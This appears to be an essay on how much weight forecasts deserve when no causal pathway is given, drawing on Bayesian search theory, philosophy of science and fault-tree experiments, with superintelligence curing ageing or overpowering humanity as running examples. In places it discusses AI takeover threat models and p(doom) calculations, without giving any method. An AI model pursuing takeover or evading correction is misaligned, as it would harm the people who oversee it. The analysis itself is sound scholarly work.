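# How Much Weight Predictions Deserve When No Mechanism or Pathway Can Be Specified

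## What it means to predict an outcome without a pathway

A prediction without a pathway names an outcome but not the steps that would produce it. Such predictions are common in writing about technology, and two of the best known are that a superintelligence will find a way to cure ageing and that it will find a way to overpower humanity. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Both are predictions that a very capable agent will solve a hard problem, made when nobody can describe the solution.

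In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that superintelligence would speed up medicine enough to bring cures for all diseases and therapies that restore the old and sick to youthful health. He describes what the therapies would achieve, such as regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, but leaves open how anyone would make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, claims in its essay *The Problem* that such a system "will be able to destroy us". MIRI also says that predicting the specifics of what the system would do seems impossible today. Some people accept both the hopeful claim and the frightening one. In *Deadly by Default*, the blogger homosabiens argues that AI is dangerous by default, yet lists ageing among the problems that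 humans do not know how to solve and that an AI on our side would.

A short calculation in Bostrom's paper shows how much can depend on how far one believes claims like these. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that rejuvenation would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of healthy people in their early twenties. That is about one death per 1,400 years of life, so life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If ageing instead resists treatment and people gain only 20 years, 60 replaces 1,400 and the limit falls to about 33%, so the difference between the two limits comes entirely from a prediction that specifies no steps.

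### Superintelligence, prediction and pathway

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which describes an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. MIRI adds economic and military capacities. Both definitions compare the system with humans without specifying how hard a problem it could solve. Bostrom once wrote on the website Edge that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are. That follows from his definition, but whether it could invent a cure for ageing also depends on biology.

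*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) defines a prediction as a statement about the future that could turn out false. Someone who accepts it expects to see different things from someone who rejects it. The paper also counts claims of impossibility, such as a Boeing engineer's claim that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the ten-person 247. "A superintelligence will find a way to cure ageing" meets this definition only loosely. It applies only if someone builds a superintelligence, and it has no deadline, so a believer can go on waiting after ten years without a cure. "Cure" could also mean anything from a slower decline to Bostrom's 1,400-year lives. The paper recommends restating such a claim in the most reasonable form that could turn out false, but warns that the restated version often rules out less than the original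 seemed to.

The idea of a pathway draws on decades of work in the philosophy of science on what a mechanism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, a definition the field has broadly adopted. Its example is the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the Earth gives off infrared radiation in turn, and certain gases absorb the infrared and trap heat. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) represents a mechanism as A→B→C, where each arrow stands for an activity that turns one stage into the next. A missing arrow means that nobody can say what the activity would be.

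In forecasting, a pathway, or mechanism, is a stated chain of causes leading from the present to the predicted outcome, specific enough that someone could check a link. The statement that an AI "will use its superior intelligence" does not qualify, because it names no step that anyone could examine. Unlike the mechanisms biologists usually describe, which explain things that already happen, a forecaster's mechanism ends in the future.

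### How complete a pathway can be

Predictions can specify a pathway in more or less detail. "It will find a way" specifies none. A rough sketch specifies a little more, such as the one the inventor Ray Kurzweil offers for ageing in an article in Fortune. He predicts that medical nanorobots will monitor the blood supply and add or remove hormones, oxygen, toxins and so on, taking over much of the work of the organs, and that this will largely overcome the ageing process by the end of the 2030s. This is more than a bare assertion because it includes a device, a job for the device and a date, but someone still has to invent the device. Machamer and colleagues use "sketch" in much this sense, for a description with gaps or "black boxes" that nobody yet knows how to fill.

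Some explanations specify most of a pathway but lack one crucial part. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make proteins. It covered the energy supply, the activation of the amino acids (the units that make up a protein) and the place in the cell where they join, but it had no step for putting the amino acids in the right order. Anyone looking at the diagram could see what was left to discover, which is much better than having no diagram.

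Engineers use a scale to rate how far a technology has progressed from an idea to a working system. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* describes nine levels, which grew out of a seven-level scale that the researcher Stan Sadin conceived in 1974. Level 1 is a rough idea, and level 9 is a technology at work inside a larger system. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Technology Readiness Levels*, invention begins only at level 2. Around level 3 or 4, engineers have moved beyond paper studies and are developing components. The levels apply to particular designs, not to outcomes in general. The space shuttle's fuel cells were at level 9, but a proposal for a major improvement to them would have started again at level 1.

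A complete pathway can still be wrong. In 1954 James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, proposed a mechanism to fill a gap in the explanation of how proteins are made. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, would have holes of different shapes along its length. Each amino acid would drop into the hole that fitted it, and neighbours would then bond. According to Machamer and colleagues, the scheme had everything needed to produce an ordered protein and agreed with the evidence of the time. Biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, was very similar from species to species, while DNA differed widely. The scheme was abandoned because such similar holes could hardly produce such different proteins.

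### Reasons for belief when there is no pathway

A forecaster without a pathway may still have good reason for confidence. A parent who marks a child's height on the door frame every birthday can predict next year's mark fairly well without knowing anything about growth hormone. This is trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that a measured past trend will continue, whether or not anyone understands its cause. Armstrong and colleagues cite Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a highly successful case. But when a trend has no known cause, there are no assumptions to inspect, so they suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law holds up well under this test, though it may need a free market. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast of a coming technological revolution, based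 on the spacing of earlier ones such as farming and industry, holds up less well because a different climate or less coal in Europe could easily have shifted the dates.

An existence proof is something already in the world that shows an outcome to be physically possible. If a neighbour on the fourth floor has a piano, for example, then it is possible to get a piano into a fourth-floor flat, even if we don't know how the movers did it. Birds similarly showed that flight was possible. The strength of an existence proof depends on how closely the existing example matches the predicted outcome. Healthy 20-year-olds prove that a human body can get through a year with a 0.07% risk of death, but not that any treatment could hold a body at that level for centuries.

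A prediction can also rest on the solver's record, which is how often a person, group or machine has solved problems of the same kind before. A driver whose car will not start may have no idea what is wrong and still expect it back by Friday, because the local mechanic has fixed nineteen of the last twenty cars. The mechanic's record matters here, not the driver's, and it matters less if the vehicle is very different from those the mechanic has worked on. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeals to this sort of record when it compares superintelligence to a chess program that anybody can predict will win, even though nobody can predict its moves.

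Some predictions have no support beyond the assertion itself. A man who has missed the last train home says that something will turn up. It may, but his saying so is not evidence that it will. An expert's unsupported assertion should count for more, and in many fields it does. But Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

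Arguments about superintelligence tend to mix several of these grounds, so two people who share a conclusion may hold it for quite different reasons.

### What a pathway adds to a forecast

A pathway most obviously adds evidence that the outcome is feasible. Each step that someone has shown to work removes one reason the whole pathway might be impossible, so a forecaster with a working prototype has far fewer such doubts left than one with a sketch.

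A pathway also helps with timing, because people can often estimate how long each step will take. Without steps, forecasters have little to add up. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges on some jet engine nozzles that reduce noise, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, which NASA regards as almost meteoric. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a nation of brilliant scientists thinking at 10,000 times human speed, but concedes that such a nation could not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times faster, just as a car 100 times faster does not make grocery shopping 100 times quicker. MIRI still expects extraordinary speed, on the ground that smart thinkers find ways to cut down on testing. But estimating how much time this would save requires knowing which tests are needed, and that depends on the pathway.

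A pathway is perhaps most useful because it supplies links that people can test and find false, as happened to Watson's holes. An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows the difference such links make to an argument. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* attacks the claim that superintelligence would cure ageing within a few years. It argues that language models learned from billions of examples of human writing, while no comparable data exists for the chemistry of human bodies. Feedback on a treatment for ageing takes years or decades, and nobody can rush clinical trials. A commenter replied with specific routes: trillions of experiments on chips that mimic tissue, quick trials in tiny worms, and repair robots inside the body. The poster could answer these one at a time, objecting for instance that the first several thousand patients to receive such robots would die gruesomely. The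 commenter had also written that there were probably many other routes "that I can't think of but an ASI (artificial superintelligence) could". That may well be true, but the poster could not raise a biological objection to it, because nothing either of them knew about worms or robots had any bearing on routes that neither could name.

### Whether it is possible, whether it will happen, and when

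People who argue over predictions without a pathway are often answering different questions, the least demanding of which is whether the outcome is possible. *Time and Possibility* counts an event as possible if it does not contradict what we know, a standard that many things that will never happen also meet. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, the futurist Joseph Voros (2017) separates possible futures from plausible and probable ones. A possible future may depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, as warp drive does. A plausible one fits our current understanding of how the world works, and a probable one usually follows from current trends. These judgements change over time. The first Moon landing started as "preposterous" and passed through most of Voros's categories before it happened.

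Something that is physically possible may still not happen, because someone has to attempt it and keep funding it, and others have to allow it. A commenter on a post about longevity for this reason asked separately whether a superintelligence could stop ageing within a few years and whether hardly anyone would then die of age-related disease. Even if the answer to the first question is yes, governments might forbid the treatment, and some people would refuse it.

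The date is a further question again, and for a person of 80 it may be the only one that matters.

The grounds described above do not bear equally on whether an outcome is possible, whether it will happen, and when. An existence proof supports possibility but provides little evidence about timing. A measured trend often implies a date. A solver's record is mainly evidence about whether the solver will succeed, and it helps with timing only if it includes how long earlier jobs took. People can easily confuse these questions. After a speaker shows that no law of physics forbids rejuvenation, the audience may expect it in their lifetimes. Listeners can make the same mistake with the frightening claim, moving from "nothing rules this out" to "this is what will happen".

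### Probabilities, base rates and updates

A probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly someone expects something to happen. A single forecast is hard to grade, because a dry day doesn't show that a 70% chance of rain was wrong. Many forecasts are easier to grade together, because about seven in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen.

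Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a set of comparable past cases. For a person thinking of founding a startup, Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests looking at the success rate of startups, of new businesses in general, of startups founded by friends, and of the person's own past undertakings. Sempere also suggests breaking the road to success into steps and giving each step a probability. Only this second method requires a pathway, so base rates are attractive when no pathway is available. However, the estimate can depend heavily on which past cases are treated as comparable. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried various sets of past cases, and ways of combining them, as starting points for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070. The results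 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call such probabilities a way of laundering speculation.

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 20 of 100 ventures will succeed, a base rate of 20%. After a year, 16 of the 20 future successes and 16 of the 80 future failures have a working prototype. An investor who learns only that a venture has a prototype should raise its probability of success from 20% to 50%, because half of the 32 ventures with prototypes will succeed. If future failures were just as likely as future successes to have prototypes, learning that a venture had one should not change the investor's estimate.

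## What probability theory says about a missing pathway

Looking for a pathway and not finding one is evidence that it doesn't exist. The evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find the pathway had there been one.

### What a failed search shows

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a pathway to the outcome exists. Let *d* be the search power, the probability that a search would find a pathway if one existed. Imagine 100 similar problems with *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9. Fifty of the problems have a pathway, and searchers find it in 45 of them. The search fails on the other five and on the 50 problems that have no pathway, so the probability of a pathway after a failed search is 5/55, or about 0.09. If *d* is only 0.2, searchers find ten of the 50 pathways and miss 40. The probability of a pathway after a failed search is then 40/90, or about 0.44, which is not much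 lower than the initial 0.5.

The general formula comes from the same count. A search can fail because there is no pathway, which has probability 1 − *p*, or because there is one and the searchers miss it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *pd*. The probability that a pathway exists after a failed search is therefore:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The starting probability matters too. If someone already puts *p* at 0.95 because of a close existence proof, a failed search with *d* = 0.9 still leaves a probability of about 0.66. The formula also assumes that searchers never accept a pathway that doesn't work, but Watson's RNA with holes in it shows that they sometimes do.

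Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that failing to find evidence of something is evidence against it whenever someone has really looked and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing existed. In those cases, the popular motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited. It is not evidence if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, or if nobody has looked at the snow. In both cases *d* is zero, and the formula returns the same *p* that went in. Stephens's argument establishes only the direction of the change, and the size depends on *d*.

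### What makes a search powerful

Search planners use this formula to look for wrecks. One such search, for Air France Flight 447, shows how hard *d* can be to judge. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and its two flight recorders carried beacons that were supposed to give off a sound signal under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing.

Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later interpreted that silence. They put the chance of detecting a working beacon within range at 90%, and went no higher because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic about their equipment. The crash might also have destroyed the beacons, and data from earlier crashes suggested that each had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance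 of hearing at least one, but if they always survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The team gave more weight to the second case and settled on 77%.

Even that was much too high. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, which gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery, and the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly, so *d* seems to have been close to zero. The team had doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map on the assumption that both had failed. The wreck was in one of the high-probability areas on that map, and a new search in 2011 found it within a week. As *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out, searchers who had treated the area as ruled out would never have found the plane.

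A forecaster can allow for this kind of doubt. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a search had *d* = 0.9 and a 50% chance that it could not have found anything. The average *d* is 0.45, so a failed search lowers the probability of a pathway from 50% to about 35%, rather than to the 9% that *d* = 0.9 would give. The failure also raises the probability that the search was useless from 50% to about 65%. Stone and colleagues reasoned similarly about the aircraft that had looked for floating debris for almost six days without success. They thought the aircraft would probably have found debris in that time if the search had worked as they assumed, and gave a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

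When people search for a pathway, *d* depends on how many have tried, how good they are, how long they have spent and how much of the space of possible routes they have covered. Coverage is easy to overrate when attempts overlap. Ten independent attempts with *d* = 0.2 each would have an 89% chance of finding an existing pathway, but ten teams who trained in the same departments and try the same ideas may do little better than one.

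Coverage is also hard to measure if nobody knows how big the space is. Stone and colleagues could be confident that the wreck was within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position, but nobody can set a similar limit on the possible ways to cure ageing. Anyone who found a good way to overpower humanity might also decide not to publish it, so the lack of a published route is weaker evidence than it seems.

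### A pathway is never more probable than its outcome

The prediction that something will cure ageing is at least as probable as the prediction that nanorobots will, because any future in which nanorobots cure ageing is one in which something does. It is usually more probable, because a cure might also come from drugs or gene therapy. Likewise, adding a detail to any forecast cannot make it more probable and usually makes it less so.

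A pathway can be good evidence for an outcome even though it is less probable than the outcome, so a forecaster need not be suspicious of a prediction just because it is detailed. Suppose someone gives a cure for ageing by 2060 a probability of 10%. She then reads a proposal for a treatment she had never thought of, checks its steps, and decides it has a 30% chance of working by that date. Her probability for a cure by any means must now be at least 30%, triple her earlier forecast, and might be 35% because other treatments could also work.

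### Many possible routes

People often defend a prediction without a pathway by saying that so many routes are possible that one of them is bound to work. If there are 20 independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one works is about 64%. This argument is strong as long as the routes are independent.

Possible pathways may not be independent. Imagine a burglar outside a house with 20 windows, any of which might be unlocked. He can reach them only through the garden gate, which has a 10% chance of being open, so his chance of getting in can't exceed 10%, however many windows there are. If each window has a 50% chance of being unlocked, each gives him a 5% chance of getting in overall. Twenty independent 5% chances would combine to 64%, but because these all depend on the gate, they combine to about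 10%.

A recent calculation about AI risk has this structure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds up two paths to human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Here *p*₁ is the probability that someone builds transformative AI, and *p*₂ is the probability that AI then takes over. Both paths include these two steps and separate only afterward, depending on whether the AI is well aligned and accepts correction. Their total probability therefore cannot exceed *p*₁*p*₂. If *p*₁ were 0.5 and *p*₂ were 0.2, the limit would be 0.1, and adding a third or fourth way for a takeover to end badly would not raise it. New ways for AI to take over could raise the limit by raising *p*₂.

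It makes sense to ask what the routes have in common before counting them. For example, many proposed treatments for ageing would have to get through the same slow clinical trials.

### Many necessary stages

The opposite mistake is to break an outcome into many stages, treat each as independent and necessary, and multiply their probabilities to get a tiny number. The Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives an example from the case of Sally Clark, a British mother whose two babies died. A paediatrician put the chance of one crib death in the family at 1 in 8,500 and multiplied it by itself to get 1 in 73 million for two. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared home. If a family that has had one such death had, say, a 1 in 100 chance of another, the chance of two would be 1 in 850,000.

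In 2016 Yudkowsky named a wider version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

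Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume all the earlier ones succeeded, and even those who remember find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. For example, a candidate who has won four contests against the odds is probably stronger than anyone thought. People also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Finally, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a longer list of stages nearly always gives a lower estimate. Ten stages at 80% give about 11%, whereas ten at 95% give about 60%, and few people can say with much confidence whether a stage decades ahead should get 80% or 95%.

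The blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky also called this estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier stages had gone well, and that he knew of only one likely route to revival. He admitted a different mistake in his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

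A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman had still not adjusted enough. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the odds of most of the later stages.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded and the result is treated only as the chance of that one route. Kaufman and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about whether people can supply good enough numbers. Kaufman points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through a series of steps, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Another commenter recalled top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, using the method all the time. These examples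 are better evidence than Silver's one bad forecast, since an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens. But a business can watch thousands of customers go through each step, which nobody can do for a route to a future technology.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of an existential outcome, such as extinction, into a part that comes through a specified catastrophe and a part that doesn't, for instance because humans lose control gradually and permanently. Leaving the second part out of the total amounts to assuming that its probability is zero.

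### Whether a route exists and whether the solver finds it

"It will find a way" claims both that a route exists within the solver's means and time and that the solver will find it. The probability of success is the probability that such a route exists multiplied by the probability that the solver finds it if it exists.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a workable route exists, and a superintelligence would find an existing route 95% of the time. Its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. A human team that would find an existing route half the time has a chance of 0.15, so the superintelligence's extra skill nearly doubles the chance of success. More skill than that would add little. Even a perfect searcher would have only a 0.3 chance, because it can't find a route that doesn't exist.

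What a system can achieve depends on whether a route to the goal exists, as well as on how intelligent the system is. Once both sides agree that a superintelligence would search extremely well, further claims about its intelligence add almost nothing to the chance that it would find an existing route. The two sides still disagree about whether a route exists, which depends on biology, physics, the deadline and how well other people defend themselves.

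The obvious reply is that skill can also open new routes. Someone who can only search on foot cannot reach a ring at the bottom of a lake, but someone clever enough to earn the money can hire a diver. A superintelligence might likewise invent better instruments, raise funds or persuade people to help. If this increases the chance that a workable route exists from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of success rises to 0.475.

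I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it turns a claim about intelligence into a claim about particular means.

 

More money buys more laboratories, but it doesn't make patients age faster. Anyone whose prediction relies on the solver's greater resources should say which limits they expect the solver to remove and which would remain.

If people have searched hard among the routes open to them and failed, that is evidence that no such route exists for a superintelligence either. It is much weaker evidence about routes that need instruments nobody has built, because *d* for those routes was low.

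### When nobody can find an alternative

Philosophers of science have argued over the closely related problem of what to conclude when scientists have one theory and can't think of another. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that under certain assumptions this failure supports the theory they have. If scientists search hard and find no rival, there are probably few rivals to find, which makes the theory more likely to agree with all observations, past and future.

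Suppose there is a 50% chance that a theory has no rivals, in which case it has a 90% chance of being right, and a 50% chance that it has several, in which case it has a 20% chance of being right. Overall, the theory has a 55% chance of being right. By the failed-search formula, a failed search with *d* = 0.9 lowers the chance that rivals exist to 9% and raises the theory's chance to about 84%. With *d* = 0.2, the theory's chance rises only to about 59%.

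The proof assumes that, once the number of rivals is known, failing to find one gives no further evidence about the theory. It also assumes that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of rivals. Extra rivals must not make it harder to find one or make the existing theory more likely to be right, and in at least some cases they must make a rival easier to find and the existing theory less likely to be right. The result holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as this isn't certain.

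Dawid and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that scientists may have failed because the problem is too hard for them. Their failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory. In the earlier example of a search that might have been useless, failure raised the probability that there was no pathway by exactly as much as it raised the probability that the search was useless.

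In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid argues that scientists can use their field's record to judge whether they are missing rivals to a theory. If earlier theories in the field also seemed to have no rivals, and experiments later confirmed them, scientists there are probably not missing many. Physicists had argued since the 1980s that only some form of the Higgs mechanism could account for their data, and they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a Higgs particle, as it did in 2012. They did not particularly trust any specific model of the mechanism, so their successful prediction also left important details open.

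*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) objects that cautious scientists usually claim only to have the best of the available theories, and that a proper study of the historical record would be extremely difficult. According to *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Tushar Menon argued that the no alternatives argument is significant only if one starts with implausible probabilities for the number of rival theories, while Dawid replies that the necessary probabilities are reasonable in a successful field.

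The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well as the ones they held, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes two older versions of this worry. John Stuart Mill remarked that there are probably a thousand further hypotheses which "our minds are unfitted to conceive", and the physicist Pierre Duhem asked whether light had to be either a swarm of projectiles or a wave, or might be something else. Quantum physicists later described light as something that fits neither picture.

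Philosophers dispute how far Stanford's argument reaches. In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) argue that its strength varies with the kind of alternative scientists have missed. In *Realism and the absence of rivals*, Dellsén replies to Stanford that how likely scientists were to find a rival, if there was one, depends on social and historical facts such as how scientific communities are organised. In the terms used here, *d* varies from period to period. A few gentlemen scholars who wrote to one another may have missed a great deal that thousands of competing researchers would find.

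Both arguments apply to predictions without a pathway. "Nobody can think of a way to cure ageing, so there isn't one" is a no-alternatives argument, and so is "nobody can think of a way to stop a superintelligence, so nothing would stop it". Each is only as strong as the search behind it. Stanford's history gives reason to doubt both, because people have regularly failed to imagine things that turned out to be real. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a superintelligence would find routes we can't imagine should also allow for obstacles we can't imagine, and history alone doesn't show which would matter more.

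### Giving "some other way" a number

The catch-all is the category "some other way", which holds every possibility nobody has listed. Probabilities have to add up to one. The statistician G. A. Barnard pointed out in *The “catch-all” factor*, a 1962 discussion reprinted in 2015, that they do so only if the list includes every possibility. He thought nobody could ever make such a list for scientific hypotheses.

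Suppose a detective gives each of three suspects a 30% chance of being guilty and leaves 10% for "someone else". Two of the suspects then turn out to have perfect alibis. The remaining suspect's probability rises to 75%, and that of "someone else" rises to 25%. If she had left nothing for "someone else", she would now be certain of the remaining suspect's guilt. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses a catch-all like "someone else" to model reasoning by elimination, which fails if there are plausible theories that nobody has considered.

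The problem gets harder if the detective finds new evidence, such as a rare coin at the scene. She then needs to know how likely "someone else" would be to leave one, which depends on who it is. She could consider only the most probable strangers, but Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, warn that implausible possibilities can matter. Suppose that 98% of the probability for "someone else" belongs to ordinary burglars, who would leave such a coin one time in 1,000, and 2% to an eccentric collector who always leaves one. The chance of finding a coin if "someone else" did it is then about 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure she would get by ignoring the collector.

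Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep a catch-all hypothesis but describe it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the old theories' probabilities in the same proportions to one another. This is more honest than inventing a precise figure, but a wide range of probabilities may not be much help to someone who has to make a decision.

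A more practical method is to estimate the catch-all from how often past answers were missing from the list. If the culprit was missing from the detective's first list in 20 of her last 100 cases, she has a reason to start the catch-all at about 20%. This is probably safer than trusting her feeling that the list is complete, since people in experiments tend to give the catch-all too little probability. But nobody has listed a convincing route for "a superintelligence will find a way", so nearly all the probability is in the catch-all, and no superintelligence has a track record from which to estimate it.

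## Experiments and accident records: how listing pathways distorts estimates

People who read a list of possible causes tend to underestimate how likely the missing causes are. Listing more causes can also make an outcome seem too likely. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which psychologists gave different people different lists and compared their estimates.

### A car that won't start

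Engineers who want to know how a system might fail often draw a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. One such tree covers radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. The waste might escape if a volcano or a large meteorite broke the mine open, or if groundwater carried it away, and groundwater might get in through a badly sealed shaft. A fault tree can include only the pathways that whoever drew it thought of.

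In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree of possible causes. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and delay a trip. It had six named branches, each with more specific causes underneath, such as corroded battery terminals or lights left on, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 delayed trips and estimated how many delays each branch had caused.

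Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. When a branch is left out, its share of the delays should move to "all other problems", because the cars still fail for the same reasons.

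| Cause | Full tree | Without starting system, ignition and mischief | Without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *"All other problems" if the missing shares had moved there* | *7.8%* | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

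People assigned most of the missing share to the branches that were still listed. Their estimate of the share of delays caused by the battery, for example, rose from about a quarter to over 40%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Removing pathways from the list therefore lowered the estimate for the outcome as well as for the missing causes.

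The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw a version without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The mechanics with the shortened tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems", but based on the full-tree answers, it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same three branches missing moved only about 16%. With so few mechanics, some of that difference could be luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

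The figures in the bottom row of the table come from other students' answers, not from garage records. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend on the list they are given, but it cannot show which list leads to more accurate estimates or whether the full tree left out anything important.

Judging the claim that a superintelligence "will find a way" is like judging a tree whose only branch is "some other way". The car experiment suggests that people may assign too little probability to that branch. However, the participants knew that cars sometimes fail to start, and only had to divide the probability among the causes. Nobody knows whether a cure for ageing exists, so the right probability for unlisted routes to one could be very small.

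### Why people neglect missing causes

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind (availability), and a cause that isn't on the page comes to mind less easily. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, so a driver who thinks of an ignition fault might count it under "other engine problems". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything that matters.

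To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability caused most of the effect, and ambiguous categories added to it. Trust in the tree explained none of it. This suggests that warning people that a list is incomplete won't help much, and the students in the original experiment had received such a warning. Trying to think of more causes would probably help more.

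*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests instead that people may start by giving every category on a list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They would start at about 14% each with seven categories and 25% with four. Across five studies, people's answers depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

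If this explanation is right, estimates depend as much on how a list is divided as on what it contains. Suppose a forecaster lists three ways ageing might be cured: "drugs", "gene therapy" and "some other way". A reader who starts by giving each option equal probability gives drugs a third. If the forecaster splits drugs into five types, the same reader starts by giving drugs five sevenths, despite having learned nothing about drugs.

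### How a longer list raises an estimate

Unpacking an event means describing it by listing the ways it could happen. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but people give the second description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a theory to explain this. In their theory, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

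*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

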